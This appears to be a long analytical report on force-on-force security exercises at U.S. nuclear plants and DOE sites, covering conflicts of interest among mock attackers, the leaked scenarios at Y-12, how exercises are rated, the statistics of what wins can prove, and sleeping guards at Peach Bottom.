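The decision left the NRC dependent on the industry's goodwill, because the law requires the agency to hold the exercises but no rule requires a licensee to supply attackers. In 2004 Zimmerman had assured critics that the agency could even create an NRC-contracted team if the industry's attackers fell short. Fifteen years later, according to Doane, the NRC had no contingency plan for providing a team itself. It could still have rejected a bad team, but would then have risked missing its legal deadline.

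### Did the attackers hold back?

No public evidence shows that either industry team deliberately lost an exercise. The Inspector General's investigators watched exercises at San Onofre, Vermont Yankee and Oconee, interviewed attackers and guards, and found no irregularities. In 2019 the NRC staff reported no sign of an actual conflict of interest in either team. These findings are somewhat reassuring, but three plants are a small sample, and attackers are likely to behave better when investigators are watching.

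The industry's team has also won some exercises. *Nuclear Plant Security Report for 2012* (Lochbaum, 2013) says that it "destroyed" a plant in a simulated attack in 2012. *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian* quotes a 2006 GAO report on a site where attackers got inside the protected area in all three exercises and reached their targets in two. These cases make it unlikely that the team always let the defenders win, but it could still have beaten very weak guards and gone easy on mediocre ones.

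The closest thing to direct evidence of staging concerns Wackenhut's earlier work as a guard company. According to POGO's 2004 letter, guards at the Indian Point 2 plant near New York City told a consultant working for Entergy that Wackenhut had carefully staged drills so that the defenders would repel the attackers. These were allegations about drills, made before the Composite Adversary Force existed, but they give some reason to take the suspicion seriously.

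The fall in bad results is almost no evidence of how hard the attackers tried. Attackers beat nearly half the plants tested by 1998, whereas force-on-force inspections at 21 sites between late October 2004 and the end of 2005 produced only three findings. But the earlier attackers often came from the plant itself, which is a worse conflict of interest than sharing an employer with the defenders, and plants had added guards and other defences since 2001.

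A better test would compare the attackers' results at plants that Wackenhut guarded with their results elsewhere. An NRC manager worried in 2004 that the company might attack plants guarded by its competitors more aggressively than those it guarded itself. If the attackers did this, or went easy on colleagues, their results would differ between the two groups even after adjusting for differences between the plants.

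Counting the attackers' victories would take too long. Suppose they won 10 percent of exercises against other companies' guards and 5 percent against their colleagues. For an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the NRC would need about 430 exercises in each group. With about 20 inspections a year and three exercises in each, completing both groups would take some 14 years.

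More detailed records could reveal a difference much sooner. They would show how long the attackers took to reach each point compared with their rehearsals, how often they fired and hit, and which planned tasks they abandoned. The NRC's laser equipment already captures some of this, storing data from each player's harness that technicians can download to summarise who hit whom. But the agency's public report for 2005 gives only industry totals, not results for each guard company.

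Even a perfect comparison of this kind would miss a team that held back equally at every plant. To detect that, the NRC could have sent a team with no ties to the industry, such as one from the National Guard, to attack a sample of the same plants under the same rules. It could also have kept the attackers' draft plans and rejected routes so that the military advisers could judge whether the team had passed over a better attack.

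## Keeping the scenario secret

Mediocre guards who know the target in advance can defeat even attackers who try their hardest. They can wait near the target, ignore a diversion and save the minutes they would otherwise spend working out what is happening. In the hypothetical attack described earlier, the guards arrived 90 seconds too late. A tip could easily have saved them that much time by letting them put on their gear early and wait closer to the building, even if the alarms, the doors and their own skill were no better.

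### The Y-12 test of June 26, 2003

On June 26, 2003, Y-12's guards won all four mock attacks in a test, including the two that simulations had predicted they would lose. The site wanted realistic data for its security plan, so the results would influence how it protected its uranium. Guards had seen the simulations beforehand. The site manager tried to find out who had let them, got conflicting accounts, and asked DOE's Inspector General for help.

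The DOE Office of Inspector General found that the two defenders who had watched simulations of all four attacks both worked for Wackenhut, the site's guard contractor. The order of the attacks was still supposed to be secret, but Richardson (2004) told a House subcommittee in *Statement of Herbert Richardson* that guards could use certain events in each simulation to identify the target at the start of an attack. If only one of the four attacks opened with an explosion at the north fence, for instance, a guard who had seen the simulations could have headed for the right building on hearing it. Other guards would have had to consider that the explosion might be a diversion.

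The order apparently leaked too. The Inspector General's inspectors heard that, after the first attack, word spread among the lower-ranked guards about the order of the other three targets. Even without that leak, if each scenario had its own target, anyone who had seen all four could have ruled one out after each attack and known the last target for certain. Planners can avoid this by preparing more scenarios than they intend to use.

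The two guards denied that the simulations had affected their actions or the directions they gave others. The site manager said that guards had taken part in computer simulations for years, but saw a problem with showing them the scenarios they would face the next day. A simulation expert at Sandia National Laboratories, another DOE site, agreed that this would give away too much. The Inspector General concluded that the results were tainted and unreliable. Y-12 had staged the live attacks partly to check its simulations, and after the leak it still didn't know whether the simulations were accurate.

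### Allegations going back to the 1980s

The Inspector General's staff then interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several described a pattern of cheating, dating back to the mid-1980s, across DOE's Oak Ridge sites, which include Y-12. They said the cheating extended to tests held during inspections by DOE headquarters.

Some of the alleged cheating depended on knowing the attack plan. Witnesses said managers had told guards which building and wall the attackers would approach, what their target was and whether they would create a diversion. About three weeks before an exercise in late 2000 or early 2001, guards reportedly learned the building, the target, the exact number of attackers and the location of the diversion. Witnesses said guards used such information to train for the particular building and sometimes to agree on a spoken plan that departed from the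 site's official one. They also placed trucks and other obstacles where defenders could shoot from behind them. In some cases a guard followed the attackers on their tour of the site to see what interested them.

Other methods of cheating required only the date of the exercise, so they could work even if the scenario stayed secret. Managers allegedly replaced weaker guards on the shift with the best-prepared ones. They also gave weapons to guards who would normally cover for colleagues at medical appointments or physical training, and kept these guards on stand-by, which could add six or seven defenders.

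Guards could disable the laser gear even without knowing the date of the exercise in advance. Witnesses said that guards had taken the batteries out or put them in backwards, or covered the sensors with tape, mud or Vaseline. The gear then wouldn't register hits, so a guard whom the attackers had "killed" could keep fighting.

The Inspector General found the witnesses credible because their jobs had put them in a position to know. But neither they nor the inspectors could produce any documents. The lack of documents is only weak evidence against the witnesses, since a spoken tip leaves none. A bigger problem is that the Inspector General did not say how many witnesses supported each allegation, so nobody can tell from the public account whether the cheating affected most tests or only a few.

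Witnesses named two Wackenhut employees, and both denied passing on secret information. They said that Wackenhut trained its guards in the most vulnerable areas, which tests also tended to target, so a guard who didn't know the reason for the training might assume that somebody had leaked the plan. This could well explain why guards had practised at the right building, but not how they would know where a diversion would take place.

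Two of the allegations have some support from the company's side. A Wackenhut official had acknowledged to a senior DOE official that sites had used stand-by guards in past tests. One of the two accused employees knew that guards had tampered with laser gear years earlier, and said that managers had acted when they caught someone. The evidence for widespread leaks of attack plans is almost entirely testimony, though the confirmed leak in June 2003 makes that testimony easier to believe.

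Wackenhut had begun work at Oak Ridge only in January 2000, after several other contractors had held the guard contract. If the older accounts are true, changing the contractor did not stop the cheating. Each new company would have had much the same reason to want good results. DOE based Wackenhut's fee partly on its performance, and Wackenhut's staff both helped plan the tests in detail and defended the site in them. The Inspector General recommended that DOE reconsider this double role and add barriers between the planners and the defenders. NNSA agreed with the recommendations.

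### The written test in the patrol car

A second leak at Y-12, nine years later, is much better documented. A month after intruders broke into the site in July 2012, DOE's Office of Health, Safety and Security sent inspectors to examine the guards, partly with a written test of their job knowledge. At about 11 p.m. on August 29, an inspector found a copy of the test in the patrol vehicle of the guard official who was escorting him. A sample of the guards was due to take it the next day.

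The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) traced the copy through a chain of emails. The inspection office had sent the encrypted test to trusted agents at NNSA and at B&W, the company that ran Y-12, and asked them to check it for accuracy. B&W forwarded it to a manager at WSI-Oak Ridge, the Wackenhut business that supplied the guards. The manager, who was not a trusted agent, sent it to two of his officers, who weren't either.

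One of those officers returned comments on the test. He also discussed the questions at the guards' daily planning meeting and emailed them to the shift captains. At least two captains passed them to their subordinates, and a lieutenant made copies for ordinary guards. The email to the captains was dated August 23, so the questions and their answers had been circulating for six days before the inspector found the test.

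The guard supervisors denied meaning to cheat. They said they hadn't noticed the heading that identified the document as a test, and had taken it for a training aid because the questions looked like the ones they were already using to prepare. The Inspector General had no direct evidence that they meant to cheat, but did not believe that so many people had missed the heading.

The wording of the August 23 email adds to the doubt. The officer had warned the captains about a "sensitivity issue" and written that guards should not have the questions "in hand during an audit". WSI's later account of the affair to B&W included two versions of the email, one without the words about the audit. The officer admitted that he had begun to alter the email, but said he had changed his mind and then printed the wrong version by mistake. He said the original warning had meant only that the questions were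 for the guard force. WSI fired him because it thought he had not been fully truthful. The Inspector General could not establish whether the second version was a clerical error or an attempted cover-up.

NNSA and the Inspector General disagreed about the cause. NNSA blamed a contractor official for abusing the role of trusted agent. The Inspector General accepted that controls had failed at the contractor, but asked why the contractor had the test at all. The federal security official at Y-12 who received a copy had thought it wasn't his job to comment. Officials from the inspection office said that federal staff at many sites didn't know enough about guard work to check such a test, so only the contractor could do it.

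The Inspector General's explanation is more useful to someone designing a test. NNSA identified a person who broke secrecy, but a contractor with a stake in the result would still have held the next test. The rules were also unclear. DOE's order on guard forces mentioned trusted agents for exercises and other performance tests, but not for written tests. The responsible B&W official said he had understood the order not to cover written tests, and had handled test questions similarly at another DOE site. The Inspector General therefore warned that other sites might have had undetected leaks.

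A written test is also a poor reason to take such a risk. Nobody gets hurt if a question surprises a guard, so the inspectors needed outside help only with accuracy. They could have asked former guards or experts from another site. Or they could have published several hundred questions and drawn thirty on the day, since a guard who memorised all the answers would have learned much of what the test was supposed to measure. Under the U.S. Department of Energy's *EA-20 Appraisal Guide* (2026), assessors who don't find an existing test still develop one with the organisation they are assessing.

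Federal managers, as well as contractors, have spoiled tests. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Alleged Mismanagement of the Department of Energy's Executive Protection Operations* (2013) describes alarm-response tests of the federal agents who protected the Secretary of Energy. The rules prohibited advance notice, but managers told the agents the day before and, in 2011, ran a practice test. Two agents said the evaluator coached them or supplied answers during the 2012 test. The evaluator called this guidance, and reported that the agents had walked through their response when they had only answered questions. The managers said they had misread the rule and regarded the tests as training. They may have been sincere, since coaching is a sensible way to train people, but a coached test doesn't measure how they would respond without help.

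### Hints at the power plants

At power plants, GAO found smaller lapses. For *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), its staff watched three of the NRC's redesigned force-on-force inspections at two plants. Before each exercise, people walked the route to check for hazards. On one of these walks, a plant employee made gestures that may have shown the guards the attackers' targets for that evening. At another inspection, guards could see the attackers taking up position inside the protected area before the exercise began, which may have suggested their route.

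GAO's staff also noted that a large number of people with legitimate knowledge of the scenario's details attended every exercise. All of them had signed a form promising not to disclose the scenario, but the form couldn't prevent a careless gesture. The gesture on the safety walk also suggests that at least one plant employee knew the target, which doesn't fit the secrecy that the NRC (2013) later described.

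The timing was also fairly predictable. Plants had 8 to 12 weeks' notice of the inspection, and the NRC followed the same schedule of daytime and night-time attacks each time. Both sides agreed on a window in which the exercise could begin, and the attackers typically struck soon after the window opened. Visitors from other plants could learn this pattern and take it back to their own plants. A guard who expects an attack within minutes can watch the fence far more closely than anyone could throughout a twelve-hour shift.

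GAO showed that guards could have used these clues, not that any had. The NRC replied that it had revised the procedure for safety walks and told its inspectors to watch for signs of advance knowledge. It also said that attackers sometimes waited longer before striking. These improvements were easy to make, but a long wait surprises guards only if attackers use it often enough that guards can't safely assume an early start.

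### Why somebody has to know

Some people at the site have to know about a mock attack in advance, because keeping it from everyone could get people killed. Guards carry live weapons, and someone has to make sure that guards who aren't taking part don't shoot at people who appear to be storming a reactor. The site must also keep its staff out of the way and steer the mock attackers around dangerous equipment.

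The Department of Energy's 2016 handbook calls for trusted agents who are both technically knowledgeable and neutral, but these qualities are hard to combine. The people who know the site best usually work for the company whose guards are being tested, and a bad result may hurt their colleagues or their own careers.

Each additional person who knows the plan also makes a leak more likely, and with enough people the risk can be high even if each is honest and careful. Suppose each person has a 2 percent chance of revealing the plan, by carelessness or on purpose, and that these chances are independent. With ten people, the chance of at least one leak is about 18 percent (1 minus 0.98 to the power of 10). With forty, it is about 55 percent. The real chances are unknown and probably vary a lot, since a guard captain has more reason to talk than a visiting radiation expert.

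The longer a test must be kept secret, the greater the risk of a leak. Under the 2026 guide, assessors planning a limited-notice test identify the trusted agents about 60 days ahead. The main agent signs an agreement, and the assessors tell the agents to share information only with others who are essential to the test. A document describing the tests follows about 30 days before the visit. So someone at the site may have to keep the date secret for two months and the content for one.

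Planners can limit how much of the scenario each person knows, as well as how many people know it. A manager who arranges the second guard force needs to know the date but not the target. A radiation specialist needs to know which rooms the attackers might enter, but can check six rooms without learning which one they will enter. A few people need the whole plan, including whoever prepares the controllers' instructions. They should have no role in training, rostering or commanding the defenders.

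According to 2021 slides by EFCOG, an association of DOE's contractors, DOE's assessors have begun using the site's own trusted-agent process for force-on-force tests and evaluating it. This lets them look for weaknesses in a process that the site also relies on for its own exercises. But if the process is bad, the plan may leak before the assessors have finished evaluating the process.

### Signs of a leak, and what to do about them

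Most of the cheating methods alleged at Oak Ridge, and the lapses GAO saw, would leave signs an observer could look for, though none of these signs would prove that anyone cheated.

| What may have happened | Signs | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Guards know the target or route | They win attacks they were likely to lose, move before an alarm gives them a reason to, or ignore a diversion | Predictions written down beforehand; a log of who opens the plan; a choice among several prepared scenarios on the day |
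| Guards know when the attack will start | Patrols and radio traffic change shortly before it | A random start within a long window |
| Managers have strengthened the shift | The roster has more guards, or better ones, than in ordinary weeks | An unannounced snapshot of staffing, which fixes the starting positions |
| Somebody has placed obstacles | Trucks or barriers stand in unusual places | Comparison with photographs taken before the site had notice |
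| Guards have disabled their sensors | A guard fights on after attackers fire from close range | Checks of each sensor before and after the attack; a review of the recorded hits |
| A safety walk has revealed the target | Guards gather near somewhere on the route | A route that includes places the attackers won't go |

A surprise like the one in 2003 is stronger evidence of a leak when the prediction is more reliable. Suppose the site manager had thought there was a 10 percent chance of a leak, and that a leak would give the guards a 50 percent chance of winning both of the attacks the simulations predicted they would lose. If honest guards had only a 1 percent chance of winning both, the two victories would raise the probability of a leak to about 85 percent. If the simulations were unreliable and honest guards really had a 25 percent chance, the probability would rise to only about 18 percent.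 An inquiry would be worthwhile in either case, because interviewing a few guards is a small burden compared with the harm of basing a security plan on a false result.

The comparison also misses leaks that help guards win attacks they were likely to win anyway. Planners can catch some of these leaks by predicting how long guards will take to respond, in addition to who will win. If a guard normally needs four minutes to reach a building and does it in two, observers should ask where he started and what he already knew.

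After learning about the stand-by guards, Wackenhut began freezing its staffing with snapshots like those in DOE's handbook. A snapshot is a good control if the managers don't know when it will happen; otherwise they can strengthen the shift beforehand. Somebody from outside the guard company should therefore choose the moment and compare the roster with those of previous weeks.

In 2003, an access log would have shown who had opened the simulations and on whose authority. In 2012, the emails preserved much of the trail, but investigators had no reason to follow it until an inspector happened to see the paper copy. Afterwards, the inspection office began using email settings that blocked forwarding and made recipients acknowledge receipt, and in at least one case its staff checked test materials with the site in person. These measures make a casual leak harder, but they won't stop someone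 from telling a friend the plan.

Recorded laser data are of little use unless someone reviews them. Oak Ridge bought equipment in 2000 that could reconstruct each player's movements and reveal some kinds of tampering, but nobody had used it that way for either of the two tests the Inspector General reviewed. The data also don't reliably show whether a guard was never hit or had mud on his sensors, so a controller still needs to inspect the gear.

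The easiest control may be to ask the guards. Nearly everything the Inspector General learned about the older tests came from people who had worked on the guard force, often under the managers they were accusing. After every exercise, someone from outside the site could privately ask a few participants what they had known about it, when they had learned it and from whom. Guards may also want a way to report cheating anonymously. According to POGO's *Cheating on Security Tests at Y-12 is Nothing New*, an anonymous source told the group before the July 2012 break-in that guards learned of Y-12's in-house tests in advance. POGO couldn't verify the tip and held it back until after the inspector had found the test in the patrol car. An investigator with access to the site's rosters and emails could have checked it much sooner.

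## Scoring an exercise and counting the results

Through 2025, NRC inspectors gave each force-on-force exercise one of four ratings. The agency decided in 2026 to drop these ratings. Most of what the public knows about the results comes from yearly counts of them, which are useful for judging the industry as a whole but of little use for judging a particular plant.

### The four ratings

The ratings depend mainly on what happened to the target set, the equipment the attackers had to destroy. The table combines the definitions in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's report to Congress for 2025 with the more specific ones in the 2026 paper by the commission's staff. The examples use the three pumps described earlier, any one of which could cool the core.

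| Rating | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The guards carried out the approved strategy and protected the target set | All three pumps survive |
| Marginal | The guards saved part of the target set, but the attackers destroyed some of it first | The attackers destroy one or two pumps |
| Indeterminate | Something distorted the exercise so badly that the inspectors couldn't determine the outcome | Controllers can't agree whether the attackers died before reaching the pumps |
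| Ineffective | The attackers destroyed or disabled the whole target set | The attackers destroy all three pumps |

Guards earn an effective rating whether they stop every attacker at the fence or stop the last one at the door of the first pump room. A marginal rating can conceal how close the attackers came to succeeding. In one exercise that GAO found in the NRC's inspection reports, the attackers destroyed three of their four targets before the guards intercepted them, because too little stood in their way. Under the later definitions, the plant would have been rated ineffective if it had lost the fourth.

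Inspectors can call an exercise indeterminate because of broken lasers or bad refereeing, or because guards won by methods that the plant's strategy and training didn't anticipate. The inspectors are checking the approved strategy, and an improvised win is poor evidence that the strategy would work for a different shift. The rule also gives inspectors a way to reject wins like those alleged at Oak Ridge, where guards reportedly followed a spoken plan instead of the official one.

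The NRC has not always kept to these definitions. In its report for 2019, it explained that it had rated one exercise marginal because the plant had not ensured that all its controllers were trained and qualified. Under the published definitions, a controller problem serious enough to obscure the outcome should have made the exercise indeterminate, and a lesser one should not have affected the rating. Anyone judging a plant should therefore ask for the reason for each rating.

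### Why a lost exercise gets a Green finding

After a bad exercise at a power plant, the NRC grades the seriousness of the plant's failure by colour. Green means very low security significance, White low to moderate, Yellow substantial and Red high. A Green finding needs no further action from the NRC once the plant has corrected the problem. Higher grades can lead to extra inspections or, in the worst cases, an order to shut the plant down.

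Every ineffective exercise from 2018 to 2025 produced a Green finding. This is surprising, because an exercise is ineffective when real attackers would probably have damaged the reactor core or drained the spent fuel pool. The NRC's annual reports give the grade without explaining it.

The agency's older criteria suggest a reason. According to the NRC's report for 2005, the grade depended on how far the attackers got into the plant, what they did to a target set, and whether their actions harmed the public. Attackers who destroy a whole target set have done about as much as they can on the first two counts, but a simulated attack releases no radiation, so it doesn't harm the public. The plant must also add temporary protection and keep it until it has a permanent solution. The grade therefore probably reflects the lack of harm and the quick repair more than what would have happened in a real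 attack.

The argument for grading this way is that the exercise is meant to find weaknesses, and a plant that faced severe penalties for losing would have more reason to cheat. But the same grade also covers much smaller problems, so a plant that truthfully says it has had only Green findings may have lost a mock battle. In 2025, 57 of the NRC's 64 security findings were Green, and the agency withheld the details of all of them.

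### The results since 2018

From 2018 to 2025, the NRC's yearly counts of ineffective exercises were 1, 1, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 and 2. The table gives all the ratings for six of those years. It includes exercises at the fuel plants but leaves out cancelled exercises.

| Year | Rated exercises | Effective | Marginal | Indeterminate | Ineffective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 39 | 36 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2020 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
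| 2022 | 36 | 31 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 2023 | 35 | 33 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2024 | 38 | 34 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2025 | 33 | 30 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 182 | 165 | 2 | 9 | 6 |

The zero for 2020 is nearly worthless as evidence because the pandemic limited the NRC to one full exercise that year. The NRC watched smaller drills at 16 other plants but didn't rate them because they left out too much of the defence, including the alarm operators and security shift supervisors.

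The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program* for 2024 lists no losses and four indeterminate exercises. If the guards actually lost all four, the failure rate that year was about 11 percent rather than zero. Over the six years, the attackers won 3.3 percent of exercises if they won none of the indeterminate ones, and 8.2 percent if they won all of them.

The failure rate is higher when one counts inspections instead of exercises, because an inspection normally includes two exercises and a plant can lose either one. The six ineffective exercises came from 94 full inspections, so if each was at a different plant, about 6 percent of inspections included a loss. That fits the estimate in the NRC's report for 2022 of one or two ineffective exercises per 20 inspections. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which thinks the NRC has weakened its oversight, similarly estimates that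 about 5 to 10 percent of plants fail each year.

The rise from no losses in 2024 to two in 2025 is weak evidence that security got worse. Plants lost one exercise a year on average between 2018 and 2025. If that rate never changed, chance alone would produce no losses in about 37 percent of years and two or more in about 26 percent.

### Comparing the results with those before 2001

The two ineffective exercises out of 33 in 2025 are not directly comparable with the 27 of 57 plants that had failed by 1998, so these figures don't show that the failure rate fell from 47 percent to 6 percent.

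But the old figure counts plants and the new one counts exercises. The NRC also cut the number of exercises per inspection from three to two, which made plants less likely to fail an inspection even if their security stayed the same. If the chance of losing an exercise is 3.3 percent, a plant will lose at least one of three exercises about 9.6 percent of the time, but at least one of two only about 6.5 percent.

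The exercises also changed. In April 2003 the NRC revised the design basis threat to include more attackers, a longer list of weapons and a larger vehicle bomb. The Composite Adversary Force replaced the earlier mixture of attackers. Lasers replaced "red guns", the NRC's term for mock weapons that players carried and aimed like real ones. With red guns, a controller decided who had been hit based on the distance, the cover and the number of shots. Plants also faced the NRC's attackers more often, which gave their guards more practice at this kind of test.

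Some of these changes should have made the exercises harder for plants to pass and others easier, and nobody has separated their effects. The fall in failures is too large to be chance, even with so few exercises, and much of it probably reflects better security. NEI, the industry's lobby, told GAO that plants had spent more than $1.2 billion on security improvements between September 2001 and early 2006. The Union of Concerned Scientists also accepts that performance has improved significantly. The two sets of results can't show how much of the improvement would remain if plants faced the older attackers, or how the plants of the 1990s would have done against the newer ones.

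### A result nobody could settle

An inspection that GAO's staff watched in the first year of the redesigned programme shows how hard it can be to say who won. At this plant, mentioned earlier, attackers got inside the protected area in all three exercises and reached their targets in two. They did so even though the plant's defences looked impressive, with cameras to check alarms, bullet-resistant positions for guards and a barrier of concrete blocks and boulders against vehicles.

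The attackers may not have deserved those two wins, because nobody could be sure whether the guards had "killed" them before they reached the targets. The laser equipment had caused problems, and some of the controllers were plant employees who had volunteered and had no background in security. The NRC concluded that the controllers' lack of training contributed to the unclear results, and that it couldn't validate the plant's strategy in either exercise.

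The inspectors still learned that problems with detecting intruders and assessing alarms had made it harder for the guards to intercept the attackers. They also found that in two of the exercises, guards left their outdoor positions once they had accounted for as many attackers as the design basis threat included, so nobody was covering the hole that the attackers had made in the perimeter. In a real attack, the guards would have had no reason to assume that the official number was right, and more attackers could have come through the same hole.

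The NRC made the plant install extra equipment before its inspectors left. The plant's owner told GAO that it spent another $37 million on security over the next six months. It raised ground-level guard positions, demolished several buildings that attackers could have hidden behind, and added guards, cameras and protected firing positions inside. In a second inspection, the NRC concluded that the plant had defended itself adequately.

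The $37 million is better evidence of a real weakness than the disputed score, because owners don't usually spend that much if the only problem is with the lasers. The successful retest is somewhat weaker evidence that the problem was gone, because although the owner had made large and sensible changes, its guards also had recent experience of exactly this kind of attack.

The public record showed little of this. For late October 2004 to the end of 2005, the NRC reported no force-on-force finding above Green, though it had not yet finished reviewing one inspection. It said it had returned to one site because of "performance issues", but did not name the site or mention the cost of the repairs.

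The same inspection also shows why controllers need training as much as guards do. Without reliable controllers to referee it, an exercise can take weeks of work and still let both sides believe they won. GAO noted that another plant had used controllers with security backgrounds. NEI had written guidelines for controllers and started a training workshop, and the NRC's commissioners had told their staff to prepare orders for any plant that didn't improve its training voluntarily.

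### What two wins can prove

Winning both exercises in an inspection falls well short of showing that a plant would probably defeat a real attack, even if every exercise is perfectly realistic.

The simplest calculation assumes that exercises are independent and that the guards have the same chance of losing each one. If that chance were 78 percent, they would still win twice in a row about 5 percent of the time (0.22 × 0.22). Two wins therefore can't rule out a failure chance of up to about 78 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

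This doesn't mean that the plant would probably lose. It means that the two wins alone aren't enough to exclude the possibility. More wins narrow the range, but slowly:

| Wins without a loss | Highest failure chance compatible with the wins, at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | Just under 10% |

Showing that a plant's chance of losing an exercise is below 10 percent takes 29 straight wins, as many as the perimeter alarm test required. A tester can cross an alarm 29 times in a day, but a plant with two exercises every three years would need 15 inspection cycles, or about 45 years. By then it would have replaced nearly all its guards and much of its equipment, so the early wins would hardly count as evidence about the current defences.

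The results for all plants together cover far more exercises. Guards lost two of 33 exercises in 2025, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.7 to 20 percent for their chance of losing one. Over the six years in the earlier table, they lost six of 182, which narrows the interval to about 1.2 to 7 percent. This is fairly good evidence that guards rarely lose this kind of exercise under these rules and against these attackers.

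But plants don't all have the same odds of losing, and the average failure rate can be low even if a few plants are weak. Suppose 3 plants out of 60 would lose half their exercises and the other 57 would lose 1 in 100. The overall failure rate would be about 3.5 percent, close to the observed one. Each weak plant would still have a one in four chance of winning both of its exercises.

In this hypothetical industry, we learn much more from a loss than from a win. Before its inspection, a plant picked at random has a 5 percent chance of being one of the weak ones. Two wins lower that chance to about 1.3 percent, which is somewhat reassuring, mostly because the plant was probably strong to begin with. One win and one loss raise it from 5 percent to about 57 percent. A regulator that sees one loss should investigate that plant closely, even if the industry's average looks excellent.

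Exercises aren't fully independent either. The two in an inspection take place in the same week, with the same equipment and many of the same people. If guards win the first because the attackers have a poor radio, they may win the second for the same reason. In the extreme case, the second result merely repeats the first, so the plant has in effect had only one trial, and its chance of failure could be as high as 95 percent. Cancellations also reduce the number of trials. In 2025 the NRC cancelled three exercises, so at least two inspections went ahead with fewer than two results.

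All these calculations allow for luck, but they assume that nobody leaked the plan and that the attackers did not hold back.

### Exercises that end too early

Nuclear plants rely on several layers of defence. If attackers get past the guards at the fence, other guards should stop them inside the buildings. But an exercise ends when the guards stop the attackers, so if they do so at the fence, the inner defences go untested. GAO's staff saw guards win early in several exercises.

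Suppose the outer guards stop 70 percent of attacks, and the inner guards stop 70 percent of those that get through. The attackers will win 9 percent of the time. But in almost half of inspections, the outer guards will win both exercises, and the inspectors will learn nothing about how the inner guards perform.

NEI told GAO that exercises would be more valuable if the attackers could challenge each layer of security in turn. The NRC thought the idea worth considering but said it would first have to work out how to do it. One way would be to record the attackers' win at the fence and then give them a fresh start inside.

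This would also produce more evidence from each exercise. If the guards won both rounds every time, ten exercises would be enough to put the overall chance of failure below 10 percent at 95 percent confidence, compared with 29 wins in ordinary exercises. Ten wins limit each layer's chance of failure to about 31 percent, at 97.5 percent confidence. Attackers who must beat both layers would then succeed at most 31 percent of 31 percent of the time, or just under 10 percent.

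The calculation assumes that the inner guards would do equally well whether the attackers had a fresh start or had just fought their way in. That may be too generous, because a real breach might already have killed some of the guards or cut their communications, and a failure to detect the attackers at the fence could leave the inner guards unprepared. Still, giving two separate scores would be better than assuming that the inner layer works.

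### What exercises are good for

A single exercise may be enough to find a fault, even though estimating a failure rate takes many. If two guards leave their assigned patrol, the inspectors know that this can happen and can ask the plant to fix it without running another 28 exercises.

This did happen at one of the plants whose inspection reports GAO read. The patrols were there to detect intruders early, and the operators in both alarm stations didn't know that nobody was patrolling continuously. At the plant that was later retested, inspectors found that the owner's list of targets, which guards need in order to take up the right positions, left out the control room, the spent fuel pool and the alternative shutdown panel.

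During the retest, the laser equipment showed that several guards had fired at attackers who were too far away to hit. The guards won anyway, so a count of wins would not have revealed the problem. The NRC advised the plant to change its training so that guards wouldn't waste ammunition. The owner of the plant that lost three of its four targets agreed to add door locks to delay attackers and to move some of its guards. In each case the inspectors could name a fault that the plant could address, which is more useful than knowing that the plant's chance of failure is between 0 and 78 percent.

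Later figures also suggest that inspectors find faults at plants whose guards win. Force-on-force inspections at power plants produced 3 findings in 2019, 6 in 2022, 4 in 2023 and 5 in 2025, according to NRC reports, including the one for 2023. Those years had 18 findings in total but only six ineffective exercises. Unless the losses averaged three findings each, some findings must have come from exercises that the guards didn't lose.

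However, the number of findings is not a good measure of security, because it can fall either when a plant has fewer faults or when inspectors stop recording the smaller ones. The NRC attributed an earlier decline in force-on-force findings partly to more mature security programmes and partly to its inspectors focusing more on the problems that posed the greatest risk.

Exercises are also much better at finding common faults than rare ones. A fault that shows up in half of all attacks has a 75 percent chance of appearing at least once in two exercises, compared with about 10 percent for a fault that shows up in 5 percent of attacks. Inspectors can improve those odds by choosing a scenario that tests for a fault they already suspect, which is why the drills and tours beforehand matter.

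An exercise improves security only if somebody tells the plant what went wrong. At the first inspection GAO watched, the NRC team identified several potential problems after each exercise but didn't discuss them with the plant. The feedback was better at the next two inspections. The NRC also collected lessons from each inspection and shared them with a group of security representatives from other plants, so that those plants could fix similar problems.

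## What the exercises missed

Advance notice of an exercise lets guards turn up rested, test their radios and report a broken camera. Even if nobody cheats, the exercise measures only how often guards win when they are ready. Their chance against a real attack also depends on how often they are ready, since it could come when they are asleep.

Suppose that ready guards win 95 percent of the time and unready ones win 30 percent. If the guards are unready one night in four, they will defeat about 79 percent of attacks on random nights. More announced exercises would only make the 95 percent figure more precise. Attackers who had watched the site, or had a friend on the guard force, could choose a night when the guards were unready and would usually win.

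### Asleep in the ready room

In 2007 Kerry Beal, a guard at the Peach Bottom nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, filmed colleagues dozing on duty. The plant's operator, Exelon, hired its guards from Wackenhut, which also supplied the industry's mock attackers. According to a follow-up inspection report by the NRC (2007), Beal filmed on four dates between March and August, and on March 12 he caught five guards at once. The videos showed ten guards, all from the same team.

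The guards were in the ready room, where those not on patrol or at a post may eat, read or relax, as long as they can respond at once. So many were what the NRC called "inattentive" that the plant had fewer responders available than the minimum it was supposed to maintain.

The NRC had staged a force-on-force exercise at Peach Bottom on April 16, 2006, less than 11 months before the first video, and recorded no findings. The plant had set up the ready room in 2004 partly to strengthen its defence in these exercises. The result may well have been accurate for that day, since nobody has shown that guards slept on duty in 2006. But applying it to March 2007 would have meant assuming that the guards in the ready room were awake.

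The NRC argued that, because a plant has layers of defence, one sleeping guard doesn't put the whole site at risk. This is a good argument if guards fall asleep independently. If five guards each slept 5 percent of the time, independently of one another, a check would find all five asleep about once in 3.2 million times. At Peach Bottom, a mobile phone video showed five guards asleep at once. They shared a room, a shift and supervisors, and once some guards tolerate sleeping, others are more likely to do it. Planners should treat five responders in one room as closer to one layer of defence than to five.

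The room made sleeping easy. Guards spent parts of 12-hour shifts there with little to do. The room was locked, so supervisors couldn't walk in unannounced, and a file cabinet blocked the view from outside, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General. In April 2007 a plant committee refused to spend $150,000 on renovating the room. In July the guards moved to a larger room with a more moderate temperature, but Beal filmed three more inattentive guards in August, so discomfort was not the only cause. NRC investigators later concluded that several guards had been deliberately inattentive.

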